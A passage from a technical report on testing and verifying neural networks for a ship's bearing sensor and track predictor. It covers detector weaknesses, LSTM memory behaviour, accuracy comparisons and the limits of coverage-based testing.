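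Developers can reduce a ship detector's reliance on wakes by training it with extra labels for hulls and wakes and penalising it for relying on the wake. This raised precision on vessels with little or no wake to 54.6% and cut false detections to 62, but the developers first had to suspect that the network was relying on the wake.

A network can also rely on the wrong part of the ship. In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) studied classifiers trained on photographs of 26 types of vessel. They divided each vessel into six parts, pasted in the same part from another vessel, and recorded whether the answer changed. After they corrected for the effects of pasting, the hull accounted for 46% of the classifier's sensitivity, although ship types differ mostly in their superstructure. For 44% of the vessels, replacing a single part was enough to change the answer. They did not correct this figure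 for pasting, so visible seams may account for some of the changes.

When the hull and superstructure came from different ship types, the classifier predicted the superstructure's type 73% of the time and the hull's type only 4.8%. A mismatched hull therefore mostly makes the classifier less certain and seldom leads it to predict the hull's type. This matters for the bearing sensor, which has to tell cargo ships from other vessels.

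Mohammad and Younis also planted a false clue by tinting hulls red or blue so that the colour matched the label in 90% of the training images. Recolouring the hull then changed 39% of the network's previously correct answers. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups of images reduced this to 12%, but developers can only use that method if they know the false clue and label it. On the ordinary ship photographs, where nobody knew which clues were false, none of the methods that work without such labels measurably reduced the network's dependence on the hull.

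### Distance, weather and unfamiliar ships

Liang and colleagues have the largest set of measurements from a ship's own viewpoint. A 35-metre supply vessel recorded video off Zhoushan, China, for three months, and the researchers labelled 381,378 ships in 100,576 images. The table gives average precision, in per cent, for three of their convolutional detectors. "Small" ships cover less than 1,024 pixels (32 by 32) of the image, and "large" ships cover more than 9,216 (96 by 96).

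| Detector | Small | Medium | Large | Normal | Fog | Glare | Low light | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX-S | 50.0 | 69.5 | 86.0 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 69.8 | 60.5 |
| YOLOv8-S | 33.5 | 69.1 | 87.2 | 61.7 | 67.1 | 63.9 | 69.9 | 56.7 |
| CenterNet | 31.1 | 58.1 | 80.9 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 53.7 | 61.7 | 45.4 |

Apparent size makes by far the biggest difference. Through the bearing sensor's wide lens, the 200-metre cargo ship would still count as small at one nautical mile, even broadside on. At a closing speed of 20 knots, that distance takes three minutes to cover.

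Part of the gap arises because the score averages over ten minimum overlaps between the predicted box and the true one, from 0.50 to 0.95. A box of 10 by 10 pixels that is two pixels too far to the side has an overlap of 0.67 and meets only four of the ten, while a box of 100 by 100 pixels with the same error meets all ten. Two pixels near the middle of the original frame are only 0.16° of bearing, so a detection can score low and still be good enough for this purpose. Distance estimates are more sensitive to small errors in the box. In *Aerial Maritime Vessel Detection and Identification* (2025), which used a drone's camera, shifting the centre of the box by one pixel changed the estimated distance by tens of metres.

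The convolutional detectors also missed small ships in sample images that Liang and colleagues examined. Higher resolution can help. When they increased the input size for a Mamba detector, a newer type, from 640 by 640 to 1333 by 800 pixels, its score on small ships rose from 3.7% to 34.5%. However, its speed on a powerful graphics card fell from 7.9 to 3.0 frames a second, while the bearing sensor's camera delivers 15 frames a second.

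Liang and colleagues write that fog degraded every model, but in their figures all ten convolutional detectors did better in fog than in normal conditions. A likely explanation is that the foggy images contain ships that are easier to detect, since a distant ship that nobody can see gets no label and doesn't count as a miss. Rain is the only condition in which all ten did worse, by 5 to 8 points. A fair test of fog would need the same scene with and without it, or another sensor such as radar to establish which ships were there.

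*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard formula for adding haze to images to create artificial training data. The formula suggests why fog should matter. Haze multiplies each pixel's true value by a transmission factor t and adds a uniform brightness, so the difference between sky and hull is also multiplied by t. If t is 0.2, the edge filter's sum falls from 450 to 90. Adding the bias of −100 gives −10, and the neuron that marked the edge of the hull turns off.

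The bearing sensor's domain includes glare from a low sun but not rain, fog or spray. Liang and colleagues found that every kind of detector missed ships in glare, although average scores hardly fell. They have no category for spray, and they removed badly blurred images. They also removed every image without a ship, so we can't tell from their results how often a detector would raise a false alarm on an empty sea.

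Bad weather also weakens the case for simply adding cameras. Peleska and colleagues calculate that a train with three two-channel camera units, all of which must agree, could keep dangerous failures below one per ten million hours at speeds up to 120 km/h. The calculation depends on the channels failing independently, but heavy rain affects every camera on a ship at once.

Performance falls further in unfamiliar waters. When trained on images from Zhoushan, YOLOX-S scored 67.6% on test images from the same dataset, but 42.2% on a mixture of images from that dataset and two others. When Liang and colleagues trained it on each of the other two datasets instead, it scored 28.7% and 22.2% on the same mixture. The mixture includes images from each training source, so scores for new waters could be even lower. Some of the loss may come from differences in how people drew the bounding boxes.

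A detector may also meet a type of vessel that was absent from its training images, such as a cargo ship with tall rotor sails. Ideally, its score would then be low enough to warn the crew. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) tested this on satellite radar images by leaving one ship type out of training. One popular warning method switches off random neurons, repeats the calculation and measures how much the answers vary. In most settings, it separated known from unknown types about as well as chance. The best methods reached 80 to 90 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Camera images may give different results, but the poor performance of a popular method is a reason to test any such warning before relying on it.

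### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a network fail. The attack works because a network adds up many numbers. An attacker who knows the weights can choose tiny changes that all push the sum in the same direction, whereas random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so most of it cancels out.

For a ship's camera, ordinary conditions such as rain and distant ships matter much more than deliberate attacks. An attacker would have to alter the video feed or put a pattern on a real vessel. Anyone who controls the feed can erase a ship from it without having to fool the network, which is a problem for conventional cybersecurity. A painted pattern would have to keep working as the distance, angle and light change, and few ships have a reason to hide from vessels that might hit them.

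Adversarial inputs are useful to a tester because they show how small a change can mislead a network. Local robustness means that no change within a stated small range alters the network's answer. It rules out such failures only for the images an auditor has checked, and it offers little protection against spray on the lens, which can change thousands of pixels by far more than that range.

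## What makes LSTM networks hard to verify

The bearing sensor's network processes each camera frame separately, but an LSTM can give different predictions for the same AIS report, depending on the reports before it. A tester therefore has to judge whole sequences of reports.

### One step of the calculation

At each step t, an LSTM combines the new input xₜ with two lists of numbers from the previous step, the hidden state hₜ₋₁ and the cell state cₜ₋₁. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the cell state as long-term memory and the hidden state as short-term memory. The equations are:

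| Part | Equation |
|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(Wf · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + bf) |
| Input gate | iₜ = σ(Wi · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + bi) |
| Candidate value | gₜ = tanh(Wg · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + bg) |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(Wo · [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + bo) |
| Cell state | cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ) |

Wf, Wi, Wg and Wo are tables of learned weights, and bf, bi, bg and bo are learned constants. The square brackets join two lists into one, and × multiplies lists entry by entry. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, while tanh gives a value between −1 and 1. The forget gate controls how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate controls how much of the candidate value is added, and the output gate controls how much of the new cell state passes through tanh into the hidden state.

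This example uses an LSTM with a single cell and invented weights. The new input is 0.5, the old hidden state is 0.2 and the old cell state is 0.8.

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | σ(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 + 1) = σ(2.2) | 0.90 |
| Input gate | σ(−1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.1) = σ(0.4) | 0.60 |
| Candidate value | tanh(0.5 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.1) = tanh(−0.5) | −0.46 |
| Output gate | σ(1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.15) = σ(0.85) | 0.70 |
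| Cell state | 0.90 × 0.8 + 0.60 × (−0.46) | 0.44 |
| Hidden state | 0.70 × tanh(0.44) | 0.29 |

If the old hidden state had been −0.2 and the old cell state −0.8, the same input would have given a new hidden state of −0.49. A real network has many such cells. The LSTM that Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026) tested in *Protocol before progress* has two layers of 256 cells, so it carries 1,024 numbers from each step to the next.

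### No correct answer for a single report

A single AIS report, such as one giving a speed of 12 knots and a course of 090°, doesn't determine the correct prediction. If the ship has held that course for ten minutes, a sensible prediction is that it will continue straight on, but if it has been turning steadily to starboard, a sensible prediction is that it will keep turning. A tester therefore can't build up confidence by checking reports one at a time.

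Some faults appear only in particular sequences. A predictor might handle ships that slow down and ships that turn, but fail when a ship slows down before it turns. Tests of each manoeuvre alone would miss the fault. Conventional software can have such faults too, but its memory is usually easier to test. The collision alarm only has to store whether the officer has acknowledged a target, so its memory has two states. Nobody has a similar list of states for an LSTM's 1,024 numbers, although *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie et al., 2019) groups such values into abstract states that testers can count.

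The track predictor's input has only 240 numbers (60 reports of four values each), while the detector's resized frame has 1.2 million. But the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length. If a ship could turn to port, turn to starboard or go straight in each ten-second interval, there would be about 4 × 10²⁸ possible sequences over 60 intervals. Real ships can't change their turn that often. If each choice lasts a minute, there are 59,049 possible sequences over ten minutes and 3.5 billion over 20 minutes, all for one starting speed and with no missing reports.

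### Gates multiply curved functions

The on/off patterns of ReLU networks don't apply to an LSTM, because sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves without a sharp switch.

The LSTM also multiplies these curves together. If the candidate value changes from −0.9 to 0.9, the cell state changes by 1.76 when the input gate is at 0.98, but by only 0.04 when the gate is at 0.02. A test could therefore cover the candidate's whole range while the gate is almost closed and barely affect the output.

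*DiffRNN* (2020) cites these products as the reason LSTMs are harder to bound mathematically than simpler networks. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) still treats them as the key challenge, although proof methods can enclose each product between simpler surfaces.

### How long a false report lasts

If the track predictor receives an AIS report with a false speed at step t, the report adds iₜ × gₜ to the cell state. Every later step multiplies this contribution by the forget gate, so if the gate stayed constant at f, the share left after n steps would be fⁿ.

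With a forget gate of 0.95, the false report's direct contribution would halve after about 13.5 steps, or 135 seconds at one report every ten seconds. At 0.99, it would take 69 steps, or 11.5 minutes, which is longer than the predictor's ten-minute input. If the false report were the first of the 60 in that input, 5% of its direct contribution would remain at the last report with a gate of 0.95, and 55% with 0.99.

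Real forget gates vary with the input, and each cell has its own. The false report also changes the hidden state, which feeds into every gate and candidate value at the next step. This feedback can lengthen the effect, for example by pushing the forget gate towards 1 or producing more wrong candidate values, or shorten it by pushing the forget gate towards 0. A tester can measure the total effect by inserting the same false report at each of the 60 positions in turn and comparing the predictions, but the result holds only for that track and that error.

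A more general guarantee is possible for some networks. *LSTM Neural Networks* (2019) derives a condition on the weights that ensures input-to-state stability, meaning that the effect of the starting state fades and bounded inputs have only a bounded effect. Developers can try to enforce this condition during training. Stability limits how far a false report can disturb the network's memory, but a stable network can still predict the wrong track.

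### Starting states and resets

Before an LSTM network processes its first input, the program has to supply a hidden state and a cell state, which are zero by default. The first few outputs depend partly on this arbitrary choice. Developers can let the network run for a while before using its output, a method called washout, but *Multi-Step Prediction of Dynamic Systems with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) notes that there is no deterministic way to choose how long.

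The evidence on how much an LSTM's starting state matters is mixed. In *Initializing LSTM internal states via manifold learning* (2021), an LSTM modelled an oscillating system, and its prediction settled into the wrong phase of the cycle when the warm-up was too short. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) found that starting from zeros made predictions of a simulated billiard ball less accurate. Accuracy fell much more for LSTMs than for gated recurrent units (GRUs), a related type of network. But preliminary experiments in *Trajectory saliency detection using consistency-oriented latent codes from a recurrent auto-encoder* (2020) found no significant difference between starting from zeros, random numbers and learned values. None of these experiments involved predicting ship tracks, so a supplier would have to measure the effect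 on its own network. With random starting values, a frozen model would also no longer give exactly repeatable results.

The supplier also has to specify when the memory returns to its starting values. The track predictor in the running example resets its memory before each set of 60 reports, so a tester can reproduce any prediction from those reports alone. If it carried its memory over from one set to the next, a prediction could depend on reports from hours earlier.

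Failing to reset the LSTM's internal state could also carry one ship's history into the prediction for another. This fault would be in the ordinary code around the network, and it is easy to test for. A tester can run ship B's reports alone, then again straight after ship A's, and check that both predictions for ship B are identical.

### Missing and irregular reports

An LSTM's equations process inputs in order but don't account for the time between them, so reports ten seconds apart and reports three minutes apart are treated the same unless developers add the elapsed time as an input. According to Schöller (2026), in *Probabilistic Ship Trajectory Forecasting using Transformer Models on AIS Data*, ships send position reports every two seconds to every three minutes, depending on their speed and activity. In Raisi and Nazarzehi Had's data, the median interval was 10 seconds in Danish waters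 but 70 seconds in the US Gulf, where the archive appears to enforce a minimum interval. Sixty reports would therefore cover about 10 minutes in Danish waters but about 70 minutes in the US Gulf.

Reports also go missing. Chang and Kim (2026), in *Robust vessel trajectory prediction under long missing gaps*, list causes including satellite and shore-station outages, human error and environmental interference. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CmIVTP*, add that reports can arrive late and that some crews switch the equipment off to avoid detection.

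Developers usually fill the gaps by drawing a straight line between the reports on either side. Suppose a ship travels at 12 knots for three minutes without a report, heading due east for the first half and due north for the second. The straight line would show it moving north-east at 8.5 knots, which it never did. Chang and Kim warn that such errors can distort predictions when a network treats invented positions as real ones. This method also requires the report at the end of the gap, so Schöller makes a new prediction only when a new report arrives. This avoids inventing the ship's latest position, but the crew has to rely on an older prediction in the meantime.

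An auditor can't assume that published accuracy figures cover long gaps in a ship's track. *EnvShip* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compares predictors in four regions, fills gaps of up to two minutes but not longer ones. Its results therefore don't show how well a predictor works when a ship disappears for five minutes and returns on a new course.

### The Kalman filter also has memory

The Kalman filter is a conventional method for tracking moving objects. When the filter tracks a ship, its memory typically consists of an estimated position and velocity, and a table describing how uncertain they are.

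The filter predicts where the ship should be now, then moves its estimate a fraction K, called the gain, of the way towards the new report. In one dimension, K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the prediction and R is the variance of the report. Suppose the prediction is 1,000 metres along the track with a standard deviation of 30 metres, and the report is 1,040 metres with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The gain is 900/(900 + 100) = 0.9, so the new estimate is 1,036 metres. Its variance is (1 − 0.9) × 900 = 90, which gives a standard deviation of 9.5 metres.

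The gain in a standard Kalman filter depends on the motion model, the assumed errors and the timing of the reports, but not on the reported positions. An engineer can therefore calculate in advance how quickly a false report's influence will fade. An LSTM's gates serve a similar purpose, but they change with the reports themselves, so the influence fades at a different rate for each sequence.

Engineers can also calculate the Kalman filter's accuracy. *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* (2025) gives formulas for its mean squared error along a fixed track and compares the results with 100,000 simulated runs. For an LSTM, testers mostly have to estimate the average error from recorded or simulated tracks.

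A Kalman filter's error estimate is reliable only if ships move roughly as its model assumes. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) assumes that other vessels move at constant velocity because more detailed information about them is usually unavailable. When a ship turns, the error of such a filter can be far larger than estimated. *CRHT* (Schiøtz, Hage and colleagues, 2026) compared a constant-velocity Kalman filter with two transformers at predicting the positions of cargo ships and tankers in Danish waters. After one hour, the filter's mean error was 3.60 km, and the transformers' mean errors were 2.41 and 2.07 km.

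A plain LSTM outputs a position without any error estimate. Developers can train a network to provide one, as Schöller did with a transformer that outputs a range meant to contain the true position 95% of the time. But the network's equations don't guarantee that 95% rate, so a tester has to check it against recorded tracks.

### How accurate LSTM track predictors are

Two studies from 2026 compared LSTMs with other methods on ships that were not in the training data. Ma and colleagues used data from 2025, with positions every 20 seconds. Their networks received 10 minutes of history to predict 10 minutes ahead and 30 minutes of history to predict 60 minutes ahead. In the study by Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, the data covered one month in each area, and the networks received three hours of history at ten-minute intervals. The table shows the mean distance between the predicted and true positions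 at the end of the prediction period.

| Study and waters | Time ahead | LSTM | Constant speed and course | Best other type of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, Denmark | 10 min | 0.24 km | 0.23 km | 0.22 km |
| Ma and colleagues, Denmark | 60 min | 1.54 km | not given | 1.49 km |
| Ma and colleagues, US | 60 min | 3.06 km | not given | 2.58 km |
| Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, Denmark | 1 hour | 2.43 km | 3.56 km | 2.23 km |
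| Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, Denmark | 3 hours | 8.51 km | 16.53 km | 7.82 km |
| Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, US Gulf | 1 hour | 2.16 km | 3.69 km | 2.20 km |
| Raisi and Nazarzehi Had, US Gulf | 3 hours | 7.76 km | 15.33 km | 8.04 km |

The studies selected their tracks differently, so only figures within the same row are comparable. The first row is closest to the running example. At ten minutes, the LSTM was no better than dead reckoning, which assumes the ship keeps its last reported speed and course and is far easier to verify.

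The LSTM was more accurate than dead reckoning on turns but less accurate on straight tracks. Averaged over the ten minutes, its error was 319 metres on the tracks with the strongest turns, against 383 for dead reckoning, and 43 metres on the straightest tracks, against 27. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had found a similar pattern for predictions one hour ahead, comparing an LSTM with the assumption of constant speed and course. When a ship turned by at least 30° at some point in the next three hours, the LSTM's error was 34% lower in Danish waters and 44% lower in the US Gulf. When a ship kept its course and speed, the LSTM's error was 8% lower in Danish waters but 18% higher in the Gulf.

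An average error also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. For predictions three hours ahead in Danish waters, half of the LSTM's errors were below 5.4 km, but one in ten was above 19.4 km. *Reliability comparison of vessel trajectory prediction models via Probability of Detection* (2025) uses a measure closer to a safety requirement. For ships on the Rhine, it estimates the probability that the error stays below a chosen limit at each minute of the prediction, with separate results for situations such as overtaking.

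A predictor that receives only AIS reports has no information about land. When Ma and colleagues added the distance to the shore as an input, the LSTM's average error over ten minutes in Danish waters fell from 93 to 86 metres. In Norwegian waters, however, dead reckoning had an average error of 108 metres, compared with 128 for the best network, an LSTM with the same shoreline data.

### Unfamiliar waters

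Raisi and Nazarzehi Had also withheld part of each area from training. In familiar Danish waters, the LSTM's one-hour error was 32% lower than that of a baseline that assumed constant speed and course. When they trained the LSTM on the eastern side and tested it on the western side, its error was 40% higher than the baseline's. This was partly because the western side had more fishing boats, and the gap shrank to 6% when the researchers reweighted the results to match the types of ship in the training data. In a similar test in the US Gulf, the LSTM's error was 14% higher than the baseline's. Between 39% and 51% of the test ships in these two experiments also appeared in the training data, so errors could be larger when both the ship and the waters are new.

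Shorter predictions may transfer better to new waters. Ma and colleagues trained an LSTM on Danish ship tracks and shoreline data, then tested it in US waters. Its average error over ten minutes was 106 metres, compared with 100 metres for the same design trained on US tracks.

The choice of input can greatly affect how well a network predicts ship tracks in waters it was not trained on. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had's LSTM receives each ship's movement since the previous step, its speed and its course, but not its location. One of their transformers, TrAISformer, receives positions as cells on a fixed map. On the Danish side, which was not used for training, TrAISformer's mean error at one hour was 15 km, while the LSTM's was about 4 km. The track predictor in the running example receives latitude and longitude, so it could also learn patterns tied to particular places. Its developers could reduce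 this risk by converting positions into movements.

### Where newer networks have replaced LSTMs

Many recent track predictors use transformers instead of LSTMs. Schiøtz and colleagues tried a GRU to produce the predictions but dropped it after poor results, which they attribute to compressing 64 steps of history into one fixed-size vector. Chang and Kim still use an LSTM to produce the predicted positions, but they process the history with a transformer, which can give less weight to positions the program filled in.

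Direct comparisons favour transformers less clearly. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had's LSTM had errors within 10% of TrAISformer's at every horizon in Danish waters and did slightly better in the US Gulf, with 1.1 million weights to TrAISformer's 7.4 million. TrAISformer's published figures look much better because its developers made 16 predictions for each track and counted only the one closest to the truth. That method gave a one-hour error of 1.05 km in Danish waters, compared with 2.23 km for a single prediction. A ship's crew can't pick the best of 16 predictions because they don't yet know where the other ship will go.

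In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the strongest network without map data was usually a temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the sequence of positions. It beat the plain LSTM in Danish waters at 10 and 60 minutes, and in US waters at 60 minutes. It should also be easier to verify, because it has no gates and no memory to initialise or reset. If its developers use ReLU, it has the same kind of on/off patterns as other convolutional networks. A tester would still have to choose among a huge number of possible sequences and decide what counts as a correct prediction for each.

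## Structural tests for convolutional networks

Structural testing comes from ordinary software, where testers measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, then create new tests to exercise the rest. One photograph usually exercises all of a ship detector's code, so researchers measure the activity of its neurons instead. They expected tests that covered more of a network's internal behaviour to find more of its faults. Later experiments mostly contradict this, although the measures may still help testers find gaps in their data.

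### From single neurons to surprise

Pei and colleagues proposed the first such measure, neuron coverage, as part of DeepXplore, their program for generating test inputs. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test:

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Here T is the set of tests, N is the set of neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and vertical bars denote the number of elements in a set. A higher threshold gives lower coverage, and the method includes no rule for choosing the threshold. Pei and colleagues used 0, 0.25 and 0.75 in different experiments.

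Once a neuron has passed the threshold, neuron coverage ignores everything else it does. DeepGauge, a set of measures from 2018, is finer. As Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 studies, the tester first records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. The measures then compare the test outputs with that range:

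| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Sections reached, after splitting each neuron's training range into k equal sections |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs below or above the training range |
| Strong activation coverage | Outputs above the training range only |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer |

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and this range is divided into k = 5 equal sections. Three tests produce outputs of 1, 3 and 12. The first two each cover a different section, and the third exceeds the upper boundary. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 would count the neuron as covered after the first test.

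Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced surprise adequacy, which rates a whole input instead of a single neuron. The tester records the outputs of many neurons for a test image and calculates how far they are from the outputs for the training images, so unfamiliar scenes get higher numbers. To turn these distances into a coverage measure, the tester sets a lower and an upper limit, divides the range between them into equal buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test image. The idea is that a good test set should range from very familiar images to very unfamiliar ones.

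These counts are hard to use for a ship detector. Its first layer has 13.1 million outputs, so setting k to 1,000 would give 13 billion sections to reach. Many would be nearly redundant, because each filter produces 409,600 of the outputs, one at each position. One alternative in the survey, filter coverage, counts a filter as active when more than half of its outputs are positive. The first layer then has only 32 items to cover, but a distant ship affects so few positions that it could rarely change the count.

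### Four measures modelled on MC/DC

MC/DC requires a tester to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies this to neighbouring layers, treating neurons in one layer as conditions and neurons in the next as decisions. The six researchers, three of whom worked at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, aimed to produce evidence that could support a safety case.

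Let s(n, x) be +1 if the weighted sum entering neuron n is zero or more, and −1 if it is negative. Two tests x₁ and x₂ cover the pair of neurons (i, j) under the strictest analogue, sign-sign (SS) coverage, if all three of these hold:

- s(i, x₁) ≠ s(i, x₂)
- s(h, x₁) = s(h, x₂) for every other neuron h in the same layer as i
- s(j, x₁) ≠ s(j, x₂)

In words, neuron i switches alone and neuron j switches too. A network can also change its answer without any neuron switching, so Sun and colleagues added three measures based on a large change in a neuron's value. The tester must define "large" with a function g, for example g(n, x₁, x₂) = true if u(n, x₂)/u(n, x₁) ≥ d, where u is the neuron's weighted sum and d is a ratio the tester chooses.

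| Measure | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | i switches alone | j switches |
| Value-sign (VS) | g(i, x₁, x₂) is true, no neuron switches | j switches |
| Sign-value (SV) | i switches alone | g(j, x₁, x₂) is true, j does not switch |
| Value-value (VV) | g(i, x₁, x₂) is true, no neuron switches | g(j, x₁, x₂) is true, j does not switch |

The two value functions in VV can differ. For each measure f, coverage is the share of all pairs O that some two tests in the set cover:

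M_f(T) = |{(i, j) in O : f holds for some x₁, x₂ in T}| / |O|

Leaving aside sums of exactly zero, full SS coverage implies full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, because a neuron that switches must be on in one of the two tests, but full neuron coverage does not imply full SS coverage.

### Six neurons and a planted fault

The weights below come from an example by Sun and colleagues, but the output rule and the fault are invented. The network has two inputs, p and q, and two layers of three neurons. All negative values become zero.

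| First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|
| A = 4p + q | D = 2A − 7B + C |
| B = −2q | E = 3A + 6B − 5C |
| C = −p + q | F = −A + 4B + 9C |

The network reports a ship if D is greater than F. Suppose the weight of 4 in neuron A is a fault and should be 1.

| Test | p, q | A | B | C | D | E | F | Answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 | No ship | No ship |
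| 2 | 0, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 8 | No ship | No ship |
| 3 | 3, −1 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 45 | 0 | Ship | No ship |

Test 1 activates A, C, D and F, so its neuron coverage is 4/6, or 67%. Test 2 adds B and E, which brings coverage to 100%. The network passes both tests regardless of the faulty weight's value, because p is zero each time, but Test 3 exposes the fault.

SS coverage of the nine pairs between the two layers is zero after the first two tests, because A, B and C all switch together. Between tests 2 and 3, A is the only one of the three to switch, and D and F switch in response. The tests therefore cover the pairs (A, D) and (A, F), which gives a coverage of 2/9. Covering these pairs requires a nonzero p, because A and C are identical when p is zero.

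That still doesn't guarantee finding the fault. Inputs of 10 and −1 would cover the same two pairs as test 3, but both the faulty and the correct network would report a ship. Even with test 3, someone has to know that "no ship" is the right answer.

The number of pairs also grows quickly. If the ship detector's second convolution has 64 filters, each of its 6.6 million neurons depends on 288 outputs from the previous layer, giving about 1.9 billion pairs. Two ordinary photographs will almost never differ in just one of the earlier neurons. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* therefore treats all the outputs of one filter as a unit, which would reduce the number of pairs here to 2,048. On small networks, Sun and colleagues found that checking only the ten strongest connections into each neuron gave similar results to checking them all.

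### Generating images that raise coverage

A coverage-guided generator repeats a short loop. For the bearing sensor, it might work like this:

1. The program picks a seed, such as a labelled photograph of a cargo ship seen bow-on.
2. It changes the image slightly, for instance by making every pixel a little darker.
3. It checks that the result is still a valid picture. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, and some generators also limit how many pixels may change and by how much.
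4. It runs the network and records the neurons. If the image reaches a neuron, section or pair that no earlier test reached, the program keeps it as a new seed.
5. It applies a test oracle. Darkening a picture slightly does not move the ship, so the network should still draw a box in the same place. If the box disappears, the program reports a failure.

The loop stops when it reaches a coverage target or runs out of time.

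The oracle limits what this method can find. Sun and colleagues count an image as passing if it lies within a set distance of a correctly labelled image and the network gives it the same label. The tests can therefore show that the sensor misses a known ship in slightly dimmer light, but not that it would miss a type of ship absent from the seed images.

Random changes are a slow way to reach a particular neuron, so some generators calculate which change to make. DeepXplore takes several networks built for the same task, picks one, and adjusts the image to increase this sum:

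(other networks' scores for the original class) − λ₁ × (chosen network's score for that class) + λ₂ × (output of an inactive neuron)

The first two terms make the chosen network's output differ from the others'. The third activates a neuron that no test has yet activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The program calculates how each pixel affects the sum and adjusts the pixel values step by step to increase it.

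Sun and colleagues used a more exact method for small networks. Once an image fixes which neurons are on, the network's calculation is linear, so a standard solver can look for the smallest change to the image that covers a chosen pair. Each solver call took less than a second. For networks with millions of neurons, they had to switch to a search like DeepXplore's, which may fail to find a suitable pair of images even if one exists.

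### The original experiments

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 15 networks for handwritten digits, general photographs, driving, and two kinds of malware detection. For each network, it started from 2,000 seed inputs and found between 789 and 2,000 inputs on which the networks disagreed. For the three driving networks, it found 1,720 to 1,930 such inputs by changing only the brightness. Its tests had 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

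These results show that the generator works, but the disagreements could come entirely from the first two terms of the sum rather than from coverage. Pei and colleagues checked this on the digit networks by removing the third term, the coverage goal. In three runs, the generator found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements with the coverage goal than without it. Pei and colleagues argue that most of the extra disagreements found without it were repeats of the same underlying mistake, and that coverage made the images 7% to 30% more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the average distance between the generated images and their seeds, which does not show whether the images exposed different kinds of mistake.

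DeepXplore also reached 100% neuron coverage quickly, not counting the last, fully connected layers. It took about 12 seconds or less on the driving networks, starting from 12 images, and about 45 seconds on the networks for general photographs, starting from 35. The photograph networks recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and 35 images can't include an example of each. An auditor who accepted 100% neuron coverage as sufficient could therefore approve a test set that leaves out most of what the network is meant to recognise.

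Sun and colleagues first tested their four measures on ten small networks that read handwritten digits with at least 97% accuracy. Their generator reached SS coverage of 87% to 100%, with the lowest figures on deeper networks. Between 6% and 19% of the test pairs it produced for SS coverage revealed an adversarial input. They could also reach high neuron coverage with a few of the generated tests, none of which revealed a failure.

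A larger trial used VGG-16, a convolutional network for photographs. It sampled 2,000 pairs of neuron groups, and 10.5% to 14.6% of the resulting tests were adversarial, depending on the size of the groups. In one, the network labelled a traffic light as a lipstick. But as with DeepXplore, the search was already designed to find small changes that matter, and the results were not compared with those of the same search ignoring coverage.

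### Does higher coverage find more faults?

In ordinary software, a test can't reveal a faulty line unless it runs that line, so low coverage is a warning. A neural network has no faulty line for a test to reach, because its output depends on many neurons at once. A mistake can come from an unfortunate combination of values, each of which may be normal by itself. There is therefore less reason to expect higher coverage to reveal more faults, and experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

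A fair experiment has to compare test sets of the same size, because adding any images tends to raise both coverage and the number of failures. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) did this for SS coverage, using 200 sets of 1,000 images for a VGG-16 network trained on small photographs. The correlation between a set's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs was −0.54, so a tester who chose the set with the higher coverage would usually have picked the one with fewer failures. The experiment was small, with one network and one method of attack, but five older structural measures in the same study didn't show a clear positive correlation either.

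Adversarial inputs may not represent the faults of a ship's camera well, but the results for natural mistakes are no better. Guo and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the error rate on natural inputs. Li and colleagues concluded that earlier successes came mainly from generating the tests adversarially.

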